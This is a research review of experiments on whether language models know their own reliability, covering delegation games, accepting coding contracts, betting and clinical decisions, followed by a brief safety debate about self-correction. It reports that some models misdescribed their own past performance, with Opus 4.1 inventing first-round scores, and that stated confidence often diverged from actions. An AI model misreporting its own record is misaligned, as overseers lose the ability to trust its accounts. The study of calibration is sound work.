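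Six companies released the models between February 2024 and August 2025. Ackerman used 447 science questions from GPQA and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, and prepared both sets in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model first answered the questions outside the game, to establish which ones it could get right. The models averaged 48% on multiple-choice questions and 23% on short-answer ones.

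A model could do well in the game by delegating questions that merely look hard, using the sort of public information Hampton describes. Ackerman therefore controlled for subject, answer type, human difficulty ratings, question length and the share of non-letter characters, though some of these were available for only one of the two sets. Where a model's output probabilities were available, he also had it estimate what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right. He then calculated a partial correlation, the correlation between two variables that remains after removing what the controls explain.

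The partial correlation between getting a question right outside the game and choosing to answer it in the game was weak, at most about 0.3. With an ordinary correlation of 0.3, a model that gets half the questions right and delegates half of them would answer 65% of the questions it would get right and 35% of those it would get wrong. Many models had correlations clearly above zero on some question sets, but few did on all four. More recent models generally did better.

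Judging a model's decisions to delegate by whether its answers were correct is a demanding test, because a model may use its confidence consistently and still be sure of wrong answers. The probability that a model gave to its chosen answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's answers outside the game, which measures how evenly it spread its probability over the possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, the partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This is better evidence that something like confidence influenced the choice, but it does not show whether that confidence was too high, because a correlation does not depend on the overall level of confidence.

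Response competition was a possible problem here too. In the multiple-choice game, the model responded with one letter, either to give an answer or to delegate. If it didn't strongly favor any answer, it might have chosen the letter for delegating by default, as the dolphin might have chosen the third paddle. Ackerman ran another version in which some of the models first chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. Their choices generally still tracked entropy, but less closely.

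The models also relied on visible signs of difficulty, and often misused them. For nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation, models delegated more when the feature was present even though it was associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models delegated more questions with numerical answers despite doing better than average on them. Together, the visible signs often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did.

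Having a teammate somewhat reduced the models' reliance on the visible difficulty of the questions. In a simpler game without a teammate, a model could pass on a question or answer it, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. Its decisions there were more closely related to visible difficulty than in the Delegate Game. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings generally followed visible difficulty more closely, and entropy less closely, than their choices in the Delegate Game did.

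The models' explanations of their choices were also unreliable. When Claude Opus 4.1 was allowed to explain itself, it sometimes made up its score from the first round, giving 22% when it delegated one question and 64% when it kept another. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Introspection in LLMs*, letting Opus 4.1 write more did not improve its performance in the game.

A model that answered questions where it was stronger than its teammate and delegated the rest could have made the team more accurate than either member alone. The balanced system in the table would raise the team's accuracy from 50% to about 60% if its teammate were independently right half the time. The system that answers nearly everything would reach only about 52%, despite being just as sensitive. In Ackerman's experiment, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team outperformed its better member, by 5.4 percentage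 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member alone.

In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model has to anticipate its own answer. It sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt says, sometimes falsely, that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Because models often change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared the results with those from a prompt that said only that the answer had been lost. The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both multiple-choice sets in a way that other strategies, such as random guessing, could not explain. The models that did well here were not generally those that did well at delegating, so anticipating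 an answer seems to be a different ability from judging whether it is right.

The trend in Ackerman's results suggests that more recent models may delegate better, but *Nudgeability* (2026) gives reasons for caution. It found that adding words of confidence or doubt changed how often newer Qwen, Gemma and GLM models delegated, but whether they changed their decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether they could solve it unaided. On one set of problems, Gemma4-31B normally delegated only 0.7% of the time.

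### A bias towards answering

Some models in the Delegate Game were reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate who had got every question right. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two question sets in two formats, and found a significant bias towards answering in all but one combination. He suggests that training on human preferences made these models tend to answer. Grok 3 was biased towards delegating. In one case it delegated to a teammate who had got only 5 of 50 questions right, and then wrote out the answer it would have given. Outside the game, it had given that answer a probability of 0.74.

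In his charts, Ackerman labels a bias towards answering "overconfidence" (the quotation marks are his) and defines it as delegating less than would be best. This definition is broader than overconfidence as a belief. His first measure of bias compares questions the model answered but would get wrong with questions it delegated but would get right, using weights that depend on the teammate's accuracy. He acknowledges that calibration affects this measure, so an exaggerated estimate of success and a habit of answering can produce the same score.

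His second measure uses the model's output probabilities. A question counts towards bias if the model answered despite giving its answer a lower probability than the teammate's accuracy, and against bias if the model delegated despite giving its answer a higher one. Larger gaps count for more. Suppose the teammate is right 80% of the time, and the model answers two questions at probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70 and delegates one at 0.90. The gaps total 0.30 for answering and 0.10 for delegating, so the score is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.5. If the output probabilities are the model's actual confidence, a positive score cannot come from overconfidence, because the model is answering when its own confidence favors delegating. But the probabilities are only a proxy for whatever estimate the model acts on, which may be different.

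The perfect teammate offers a clearer test, since even a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing by keeping the question. A careful model might not conclude from 50 correct answers that the teammate never errs. One standard estimate adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives 51/52, or about 98%. A model that kept answering would then have to be more than 98% confident on question after question, although the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Habit is a more plausible explanation than such extreme overconfidence, unless the model ignored the teammate's record. Virtually all of the models delegated more when the teammate was more accurate, which suggests that they did use the record.

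With a weaker teammate, either explanation could be right. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right but delegates only when its teammate's accuracy exceeds 70%. It may believe that it is right 70% of the time, or it may know its true accuracy but have a bias toward answering of 0.85 in log-odds.

To tell these apart, an experimenter could show the model one of its earlier answers, state that half of the answers in that group were right, and let it either submit the answer or delegate. If the model still delegates only when the teammate is right more than 70% of the time, habit accounts for the whole gap. If it delegates whenever the teammate is right more than 50% of the time, overconfidence accounts for the whole gap. If it switches at 60%, habit accounts for 0.41 of the 0.85 and overconfidence for the rest. As with the signal in *Act or Escalate?*, the comparison works only if the model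 believes the stated accuracy and favors a supplied answer as much as one it has yet to give.

An optional feature of Ackerman's game could serve as a rougher version of this test. The record of the first round can show which of the model's own answers were right, so an experimenter could compare how often the model delegates with and without that feedback. A model that delegates more after seeing a poor score was probably overconfident before. But the score is only an average, so a model could still be right to answer a question itself if it has good reason to think that question is easier than the rest.

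## Accepting risky tasks and placing bets

Economists have long studied overconfidence through the risks people take. Someone who opens a business in a crowded market, or keeps shares she could sell at a profit, seems to expect to do well. Two well-known studies of such choices, and the objections to them, are useful for interpreting a language model's decision to accept a contract or place a bet.

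### Entrants and executives

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had groups of players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. The market had room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants, who shared $50 according to their rank. Every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out got nothing, so the entrants as a group lost money if they exceeded the market's capacity by more than five. More players entered in rounds where the ranks depended on a test of skill or knowledge they would take later than in rounds where chance decided the ranks.

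This comparison works like the gamble with a known chance in the earlier formula. A liking for risk should affect both kinds of round equally, so the extra entry points to the players' beliefs about their own skill. Players also forecast how many others would enter. Many expected the entrants as a group to lose money and entered anyway, so they had not simply underestimated the number of competitors. Entry was highest among volunteers who had signed up knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that the other volunteers had also signed up because they thought they were skilled.

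But a player might enter more skill rounds just because she enjoys testing herself more than playing a lottery, and this would look like overconfidence. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, varied the difficulty of the quiz and found that more players entered when it was easy than when it was hard. A general taste for competition would not predict this difference. Moore and Healy's pattern would, because people tend to think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones. Excess entry is therefore not a fixed human trait, and an experiment with only easy quizzes would exaggerate it.

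Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, studied when chief executives exercised their stock options, which give the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. An executive's salary, reputation and savings already depend on the company, so a cautious one should exercise the options and sell the shares once the price has risen far enough. Malmendier and Tate classified executives who kept their options well past that point as overconfident. Investment at these executives' companies depended more on available cash, as we would expect if the executives thought investors undervalued the shares and so avoided issuing new ones.

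Executives might instead hold their options because they have private information that the company will do well, want to signal faith in it to investors, or mind risk less than most people do. Malmendier and Tate found that these executives did not, on average, earn more by holding the options than they would have by exercising them and buying a stock index, which counts against private information. Successful signalling should make it easier to raise outside money, so it does not readily explain why the companies' investment depended on available cash. Risk preference is harder to rule out, because the calculation of when an executive has held options "too long" assumes a certain level of risk aversion.

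All three alternatives have counterparts in language models. A model may be able to tell that the task is easier than average, training may have rewarded it for appearing capable, or it may give losses less weight than the observer assumes.

### Predicting success before the attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran the closest equivalent of the entry experiment for language models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Their first experiment measured only stated confidence. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families each of the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked how likely the model was to solve it in a single attempt, allowing only a percentage as the reply. The model attempted the problem in a separate conversation. For models that can reason before replying, they switched reasoning off, because otherwise the model could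 have solved the problem first and then reported on a finished answer.

Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failing a problem after claiming to be able to solve it would be "a very costly mistake". Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would fail. The Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their general capability rose, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. But most Claude models were worse than several Llama and GPT models at distinguishing the two kinds of problem, as measured by AUROC.

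### Nine contracts

The second experiment added a choice of whether to attempt each task. The model played a software contractor and received nine contracts, one after another, each for a BigCodeBench problem. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Declining cost nothing. The earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, along with the model's decisions, code and results, so that the model could learn from them.

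Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. This selection affects how overconfident the models appear. They built a sequence of nine contracts for each of the 512 (2⁹) possible orders of solvable and unsolvable problems. GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got a slightly adjusted set. Each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable, regardless of the earlier ones, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining every contract. A model that knew exactly which problems it could solve would accept half the contracts and earn $0.50 per contract offered.

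Two models show how differently the same experience can affect behavior.

| | GPT 4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts accepted | Almost no change | Falls to about 50% by the fifth contract |
| Average stated confidence | Almost no change, well above 50% | Falls somewhat, still above 50% |
| Ability to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones | Improves slightly | Does not improve |
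| Profit | Stays at about zero | Rises |

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average stated confidence was still above 50% at the end, even though each model could complete only half the contracts.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more without getting any better at recognising the problems it could solve. The invented systems in the previous section's table show how this can happen. The system that answers nearly everything would accept 99.4% of solvable contracts and 93.3% of unsolvable ones. It would earn half the difference, or $0.03 per contract. The balanced system is equally sensitive, but it would accept 69% of solvable contracts and 31% of unsolvable ones, and earn $0.19 per contract. Becoming choosier therefore helps a model a great deal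 if it can tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones even moderately well. A model that accepted half the contracts at random would still earn nothing.

The prompt set the goal of maximizing profit, but also told models to decline any contract they were "not confident" about. It added that accepting a contract and failing showed overconfidence, and that the model should be more judicious in future. A model that accepted fewer contracts after a failure might therefore have revised its estimate of its own ability or followed the instruction.

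### From choices to a utility function

An appendix to the paper asks whether the models' decisions made sense given their stated confidence. The procedure has four steps.

Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had made or lost (from −$8 to $8) when it received the offer. Within each group, they found the threshold of stated confidence that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. For all the models, these thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions.

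Third, they treated the threshold as the point at which the model was indifferent. Let u(w) be the utility of having made w dollars, and let t be the threshold at that level of profit. A model that is indifferent between accepting and declining satisfies

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so they set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Every other value then follows from the equation, one dollar at a time. Suppose a model's threshold is 0.60 whatever it has earned. At a profit of zero the equation becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is −1.5. At a profit of $1 it becomes 0.6 × u(2) + 0.4 × 0 = 1, so u(2) is 1.67. Continuing in both directions gives the following function.

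| Profit so far | −$2 | −$1 | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −3.75 | −1.50 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 2.11 |

Each dollar is worth two-thirds as much as the one before, so losing a dollar matters more to this model than gaining one. The fourth step measures how strongly the function bends, using a standard index of risk aversion: the rate at which the slope falls, divided by the slope. With the simplest numerical approximation, the index equals 4t − 2, which is 0.4 here, zero at a threshold of 0.50, and positive above that. The index was positive for every model at every level of profit. For most models it was roughly constant, except that it was lower after losses of more than $2.

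Barkan and colleagues call the choices approximately rational because the models kept to a threshold and their utility functions rose with profit. The second reason adds nothing to the first. Rearranging the equation shows that each dollar is worth (1 − t)/t times the one before, and this ratio is positive for any threshold t between 0 and 1. The procedure therefore produces a function that rises with profit whatever the model's goal is.

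The first reason is evidence, but it is stronger for some models than for others. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold below every confidence it reports will classify 95% of its decisions correctly, even if its confidence were unrelated to them. The same accuracy would be much stronger evidence for a model that accepts half of them. The extreme groups also contain very few decisions. For example, a model can have earned $8 only if it accepted and solved the first eight contracts. This is possible in only two of the 512 sequences, and a threshold can easily fit two decisions.

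The larger difficulty is that the method assumes the model acts on the confidence it states. Suppose the model with a threshold of 0.60 reported half its usual figure each time but made the same decisions. A threshold of 0.30 would then classify those decisions just as well, and the index of risk aversion would change from 0.4 to −0.8, which would indicate a risk-seeking model. Any other distortion that preserved the order of the reports would also leave the fit unchanged. The close fit therefore supports the paper's claim that stated confidence predicts decisions, but it cannot confirm that the stated figures match the confidence on which the model acts.

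An observer could equally assume that the model wants only to maximize profit, as stated in the prompt. Its threshold for accepting should then be 0.50. If it switches from declining to accepting when its stated confidence reaches 0.60, its implied confidence is 0.50, so its reports overstate the confidence it acts on. Under this interpretation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better judge of itself than its reports suggest, since it ended up accepting about the right share of contracts. Under the paper's interpretation, it remained overconfident, and its risk aversion partly offset the error.

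The second reading has some advantages. A model with the utilities in the table would turn down an even coin toss between losing $2 and winning any sum, because the utility of its winnings could never exceed 3 if the threshold stayed at 0.60. That would be undesirable in a contractor, and it seems an unlikely preference for a model. But the instruction to decline doubtful contracts could produce the same high threshold without any dislike of risk or any exaggeration. Offering the models contracts with a stated chance of success, like the gamble described earlier, would help decide between these explanations.

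### Betting against one's own forecast

A month before that paper appeared, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about whether models act on what they report. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's belief in two ways, by asking it for a probability and by reading the probabilities it assigned to the possible one-letter answers. Then they gave the model some capital and the market's probability, and asked it to bet to maximize a stated utility function.

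A model should decide which side to bet on by comparing its belief with the price. Suppose it thinks an event is 60% likely and the market price implies 80%. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs $0.80 and is worth $0.60 to the model, while the opposite ticket costs $0.20 and is worth $0.40. The model should therefore bet against the event, even though it expects the event to happen.

No model bet on the side favored by its own belief more than 79% of the time, whatever the belief measure and utility function. Many, including the GPT models, bet on the wrong side more often than not. With logarithmic utility, which calls for moderate stakes, most models' bets were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin toss, so they were not simply incapable of the calculation. Noise is also a poor explanation, because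 the sides they chose under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 85% to 90%.

Risk aversion cannot explain these results either, because a cautious bettor who thinks a ticket is underpriced should buy fewer tickets, not the opposite one. A simpler explanation, which Pal and colleagues do not test, is that the models ignored the price and bet on whichever outcome they thought more likely. A model that did this would pick the wrong side whenever its belief lay between 50% and the market's figure, as in the example. The prompt also told the models that the market was fair, and a model that took this to mean the price was correct would have had no reason to prefer either side.

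The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement, including the task. The coding contracts always had the same payoffs, so a model only needed to accept when its confidence exceeded a fixed threshold. In the betting task, the threshold changed with every question. RiskEval also changed the threshold, by varying the penalty for errors, and models largely ignored the changes. Models may be able to act on their confidence when the threshold is fixed but fail when they have to calculate a new one each time.

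The prompts also differed. Barkan and colleagues asked for the likelihood and the decision in a single line, with the likelihood first, so a model had already written a number such as "90%" before writing "YES" or "NO". An acceptance follows a high number more naturally than a refusal does, so the two answers might have agreed less if they had come from separate conversations. Pal and colleagues asked about the belief in a separate question before asking for the bet.

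The choice of measure may matter most. The contract study fitted a separate threshold to each model at each level of profit after the decisions were made, whereas the betting study fixed the correct side in advance. If the contract study had fixed the threshold at 0.50, as a pure profit motive requires, it would have counted every refusal at a stated confidence above 50% as a mistake. Every model was risk averse, which suggests that there were many such refusals.

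Another experiment in the betting paper supports this explanation. Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers to factual, coding, science and mathematics questions with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". They scored each model only on whether it kept confident answers more often than doubtful ones, not on how often it kept either. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, although both had usually bet on the wrong side. The two Gemini models scored 0.44 and 0.56. So a model can look fairly consistent on a test of whether its choices follow the order of its confidence, even if it looks inconsistent on a test that depends on how confident it is.

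### The Kelly stake and a season of football

Accepting or declining a contract gives only a bound on implied confidence. The size of a bet can give a figure. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 what fraction of a bankroll a gambler should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. If a winning bet pays r times the stake on top of returning it, and the gambler wins with probability p, the fraction is

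(rp − (1 − p))/r.

At even odds r is 1, and a gambler who gives herself a 60% chance of winning should stake 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of her money. An observer who sees her stake 20% can infer that she puts her chance at 60%, but only if she follows the formula exactly. Many gamblers stake only half the formula's amount to protect themselves against errors in their estimates, and for one of them a 20% stake would imply a confidence of 70%.

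The protection is worth having because overconfidence leads to heavy losses under the formula. The table shows what £100 typically becomes after 120 even-odds bets if the gambler stakes 20% of her bankroll each time, believing she has a 60% chance of winning.

| Actual chance of winning | 50% | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per bet | −2.0% | About zero | 2.0% |
| Typical bankroll after 120 bets | £9 | £98 | £1,120 |

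In the middle column, she is better than the odds suggest but gains nothing from it because she stakes too much. If she had known her chance of winning was 55% and staked 10%, she would typically have ended with £182.

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can bet well over a whole season. Each agent started with £220 and worked through the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League. It had decades of past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and could write and run its own forecasting programs. On each matchday it bet on results or on the number of goals, and then received the outcomes and new data. Its reward was the growth in the logarithm of its bankroll, which the Kelly stake maximizes.

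Every model lost money on average over five runs. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average return of −8%, and several models went broke in some runs. Only three of the 25 runs ended in profit.

These losses do not by themselves prove that the models were overconfident. The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3%, so someone betting without any skill would lose about 5% of the total staked. At that rate, an agent could lose 8% of its bankroll by staking a little over 1% of it each matchday. Even a skilled bettor can lose money over a season, and because all 25 runs covered the same matches, a season of surprising results would have hurt all of them.

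A well-calibrated forecaster can lose too. Suppose that half of home teams have a 60% chance of winning and half a 30% chance, and a forecaster who cannot tell them apart gives every home team 45%. She is perfectly calibrated, but a bookmaker who can tell them apart will offer long odds on the weaker teams. Those odds will look generous to her, so she will back the weaker teams, and they will win only 30% of the time. Her mistake is to trust her forecasts against a better-informed opponent, even though they are not too high in general, much like the entrants who forgot that their rivals were also good at quizzes. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who bet on horse races in Hong Kong, dealt with this problem by combining his own model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, and then staking less than the Kelly fraction.

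Grady and colleagues required at least one bet per matchday so that agents would not decline to take part. But they allowed bets of a penny, so an agent that knew it had no advantage could have limited its losses over the season to £1.20. If the agents aimed to protect and grow the bankroll, losing far more suggests that they bet as if they had an advantage. They may instead have treated serious betting as part of the job, since the task asked them to build models and find opportunities. And if their bets departed from their own forecasts as often as the bets on Metaculus questions did, we could infer little from the stakes about what they expected.

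The agents' methods are more informative than their losses. Experts with experience at quantitative betting funds helped write a 52-point scoring guide for the agents' strategies, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 26.5% of the points. Grady and colleagues report that the agents made little allowance for errors in their estimates and adapted poorly when their strategies failed. Giving Opus 4.6 research papers on sports prediction did not help, nor did running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Ignoring the error in an estimate is close to what Moore and Healy call overprecision. To measure overprecision, a researcher would compare the agents' estimated probability of winning each bet with how often such bets won, and compare both with the odds.

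### Would a capable system correct itself?

AI safety researchers disagree about how much overconfidence matters in the long run. Some fear that an early, very capable system could cause a disaster without intending harm, by building a technology or designing an institution that it wrongly believes is safe. Others reply that a system that capable would notice after a few failures that it was overconfident and lower its estimates. On this view, overconfidence is unusually easy to fix, because it shows up in many kinds of task and the system only has to lower all its estimates. Research also requires constant decisions about what to try next, so a system that kept overrating its chances would waste much of its effort and might never become dangerous.

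Those who are worried point out that correction needs feedback, which can be slow or expensive. A system may learn that it overrates its code, which it can test in seconds, and still overrate its judgment about the effects of a new institution. It may also need more examples than a person would to learn this, or never make the effort to check itself in a field that suddenly becomes important. Developers do not always fix obvious faults. The sceptics largely accept that estimates may be poor where data are scarce, but they find it implausible that a system good at research would be overconfident about everything, including tasks where it has failed repeatedly.

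The contract experiment is a rough test of this, because the models received immediate, unambiguous feedback and instructions for interpreting it. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 became more selective, as the sceptics would expect, while GPT 4.1 hardly changed. More capable models tended to learn better, but Opus 4 was an exception. In the same paper's experiment on longer programming tasks, several models grew more overconfident as they worked.

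However, eight results are not many. Suppose a model initially expects to succeed 80% of the time, with as much certainty as if it had already seen eight successes and two failures. After four more successes and four more failures, its total would be 12 successes in 18 attempts, so it should expect to succeed 67% of the time. A sensible learner could therefore finish the experiment with its confidence still above 50%, so the fact that every model did so is weak evidence against self-correction. GPT 4.1's confidence barely changed, which is stronger evidence unless the model had good reason to give its initial expectation more weight than the new results.

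It is also unclear what the successful models corrected. Their acceptance rates fell much more than their stated confidence, so they may have become more cautious without lowering their estimates of their abilities by much. That caution may be enough for someone worried about reckless action. But it came from examples in the conversation, so it would not carry over to a new conversation unless the system kept a record. It also does not help a system recognise which plans will fail, and most models improved only slightly at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones.

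The experiment also switched off reasoning, the most natural way for a system to review its record and revise an estimate before acting. The agents in KellyBench could reason, keep notes and analyze their past bets for 120 matchdays, but still adapted poorly. Their feedback was much noisier, though, because luck often decided whether a bet won. Repeating the contracts with reasoning allowed, on tasks too long to solve before deciding, would be a fairer test of the sceptics' claim, and Barkan and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

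## Testing stated confidence against actions when the objective is unknown

To interpret their contractors' choices, Barkan and colleagues had to assume either that a model acts on the confidence it states or that it wants only profit. Yamin and colleagues assume neither. They ask a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision on the same evidence in another. They then test whether any goal could lead an agent that believed the stated probabilities to make those decisions.

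### A near-rational agent

The agent sees evidence about a patient who either has a condition or does not. Let p be its belief that the condition is present, and let u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) be the value of action a when the condition is present and when it is absent. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest expected value. That is too strict for a language model, which may answer differently when asked twice, so Yamin and colleagues let the agent choose how often to take each action. It picks the probabilities q that maximize

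Σ q(a)[p·u(a, 1) + (1 − p)·u(a, 0)] − C(q),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The first part is the expected value of the mix of actions. The second part, C, is a cost that depends only on the mix. It is strictly convex, meaning that a blend of two different mixes costs less than the average of their two costs, so there is always a single best mix.

Different choices of the cost C describe different kinds of imperfect agent. For example, C can measure how far the agent departs from a default policy. Suppose diagnosing now is worth 0.5 more than deferring, and C uses the standard measure of distance between probability distributions. An agent that diagnoses half the time by default will then diagnose 62% of the time, and one that diagnoses 90% of the time by default will do so 94% of the time. Leaving C and u unknown therefore allows for habit, randomness and any weight on failure.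 In the earlier notation, h and w can take any values.

Yamin and colleagues impose one restriction, which is that u cannot depend on the evidence. Otherwise an observer could explain any behavior without assuming any beliefs, by supposing that the agent likes diagnosing patients with that particular evidence.

### Does the action add information?

Evidence affects a near-rational agent's choice only through the agent's belief. Its choices may vary among patients about whom it holds the same belief, but that variation cannot be related to which patients are ill. So if the stated probability is the agent's belief, an observer who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient's condition from the agent's action.

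In this invented example, two models each give 200 patients a 30% chance of having the condition and diagnose it in 50 of them.

| | Share ill among the 50 diagnosed | Share ill among the other 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 of 50 (30%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| Model B | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |

For both models, 60 of the 200 patients are ill, so the stated 30% is calibrated. Model A passes the test, but Model B fails because its decisions separate ill patients from healthy ones even though it gave them the same probability. It must have used information that its stated probability left out, and no utility function or cost can explain this. Loss aversion and a habit of exaggerating small probabilities can't explain it either, as long as they affect the choice only through the belief.

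A model can fail this test without concealing a better estimate, because its reports are noisy. Suppose a model assigns one patient a 20% chance of being ill and another a 40% chance, but happens to report 30% for both. Its decisions will then distinguish between two patients whose reported risks are the same. Errors of this size are plausible, because when Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the models' reports had a standard deviation of about 9 to 11 percentage points. Averaging several reports for each patient before running the test would help separate noise from information that the model never reports.

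### Do the choices move with the belief?

A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would pass the first test, because its actions would carry no information. The second test therefore checks whether the model's choices follow its stated beliefs.

Let d(a) = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much more an action is worth when the condition is present than when it is absent. As the stated probability rises, the agent should shift towards actions with a higher d. In symbols, the index

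Σ q(a)·d(a)

must never fall as p rises, and must rise whenever the mix of actions changes. The observer does not know d, so the test searches for any values that make the index rise. The scale is arbitrary, so the lowest value can be 0 and the highest 1. The model in the next table can diagnose the condition as absent, diagnose it as present, or defer.

| Stated probability | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
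| Diagnoses it as absent (d = 0) | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Defers (d = 0.5) | 15% | 40% | 15% |
| Diagnoses it as present (d = 1) | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Index | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.875 |

Deferral rises and then falls, as we would expect if the model defers when it is unsure, and the index still rises throughout. Its smallest increase between neighboring columns is 0.375, and no other choice of d gives a larger minimum. Yamin and colleagues use this largest minimum as their measure. A positive value is a clear pass, zero is borderline, and a negative value is a violation. With only two actions, a model would fail if it diagnosed the condition in 20% of patients at a stated probability of 30%, in 60% at 50%, and in 40% at 70%. The diagnosis rate rises and then falls, so no choice of d can make the index rise throughout.

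### Results on four clinical tasks

Two of the four tasks used real records, with heart scans and electrocardiograms for structural heart disease and a telephone survey for diabetes. For the other two, a pediatric specialist had built probability models of fever and of crying in infants. Each task had 200 cases, and each model answered five times per case. The decision prompt asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. It specified no penalties for errors or for deferring.

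The models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each patient's condition from the stated probability, then added the AI model's action as a second input. If the stated probability contained everything the AI model used, adding the action should not improve the prediction.

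| Model | Average reduction in prediction error | Largest reduction on one task | Average result on the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% (heart disease) | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% (heart disease) | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% (heart disease) | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | about 30% (diabetes) | 0.074 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair for the averages, and in half of the 16 combinations, knowing the model's decision did not clearly reduce the error. It is less fair for heart disease, where knowing DeepSeek-R1's decision reduced the error by over a fifth. A developer could not assume that a model's reports are nearly complete for heart disease just because they are for fever.

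Correcting the stated probabilities for miscalibration did not remove the failures, and in most cases it made them larger. There was little reason to expect it to help, because if a correction changes every report of 70% to 60%, the same patients still share one number and the model's decisions still distinguish between them. The correction that Yamin and colleagues used can also merge neighboring reports into one, which discards information, so the decisions can provide more information that the reports lack.

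The models did better on the second test. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with a borderline result, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever showed a violation, which was very small (−0.011). Diabetes was the weakest task, and no model clearly passed it.

Two further checks concerned only the models' reports. The first told each model that its probability would be scored by squared error. This changed the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the question did, but it moved Llama's by 22 points, compared with 10 points on repetition. The second tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives a patient of unknown age a 30% chance of disease cannot consistently give 35% if the patient is young and 40% if the patient is old, because no average of 35% and 40% is 30%. All the models typically made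 larger errors of this kind than a statistical baseline did. The models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well here, since an agent can act in good faith on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

### What passing does not establish

Yamin and colleagues prove that data pass both tests if and only if some near-rational agent that believed the stated probabilities would have produced the same data. For this result, the cost need only be convex. Without an assumption about utilities, no further test of the same data could reject the stated probabilities. But the result shows only that such an agent could exist, and the model itself may work quite differently.

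When a condition is either present or absent, the tests also cannot determine how confident the model is. Suppose a model acts on accurate beliefs of 20%, 50% and 70% about three groups of patients, but reports 60%, 80% and 95%. The reports sort the patients into the same three groups, so the first test gives the same result, and they rank the groups in the same order, so the second does too. A model that believed the exaggerated figures and acted on them could also pass with the same data, even though it would be badly overconfident, while the first model only overstates its confidence in its reports. Finding the level of confidence on which a model acts requires a further test, such as a comparison with a gamble whose odds are known.

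A model that diagnosed the condition less often as its stated probability rose would also pass the second test, because the search over values of d would settle on values that make wrong diagnoses worth more than correct ones. This model corresponds to the agent in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument whose objective is to fail. An observer can exclude it by requiring a positive diagnosis to be worth more when the condition is present than when it is absent.

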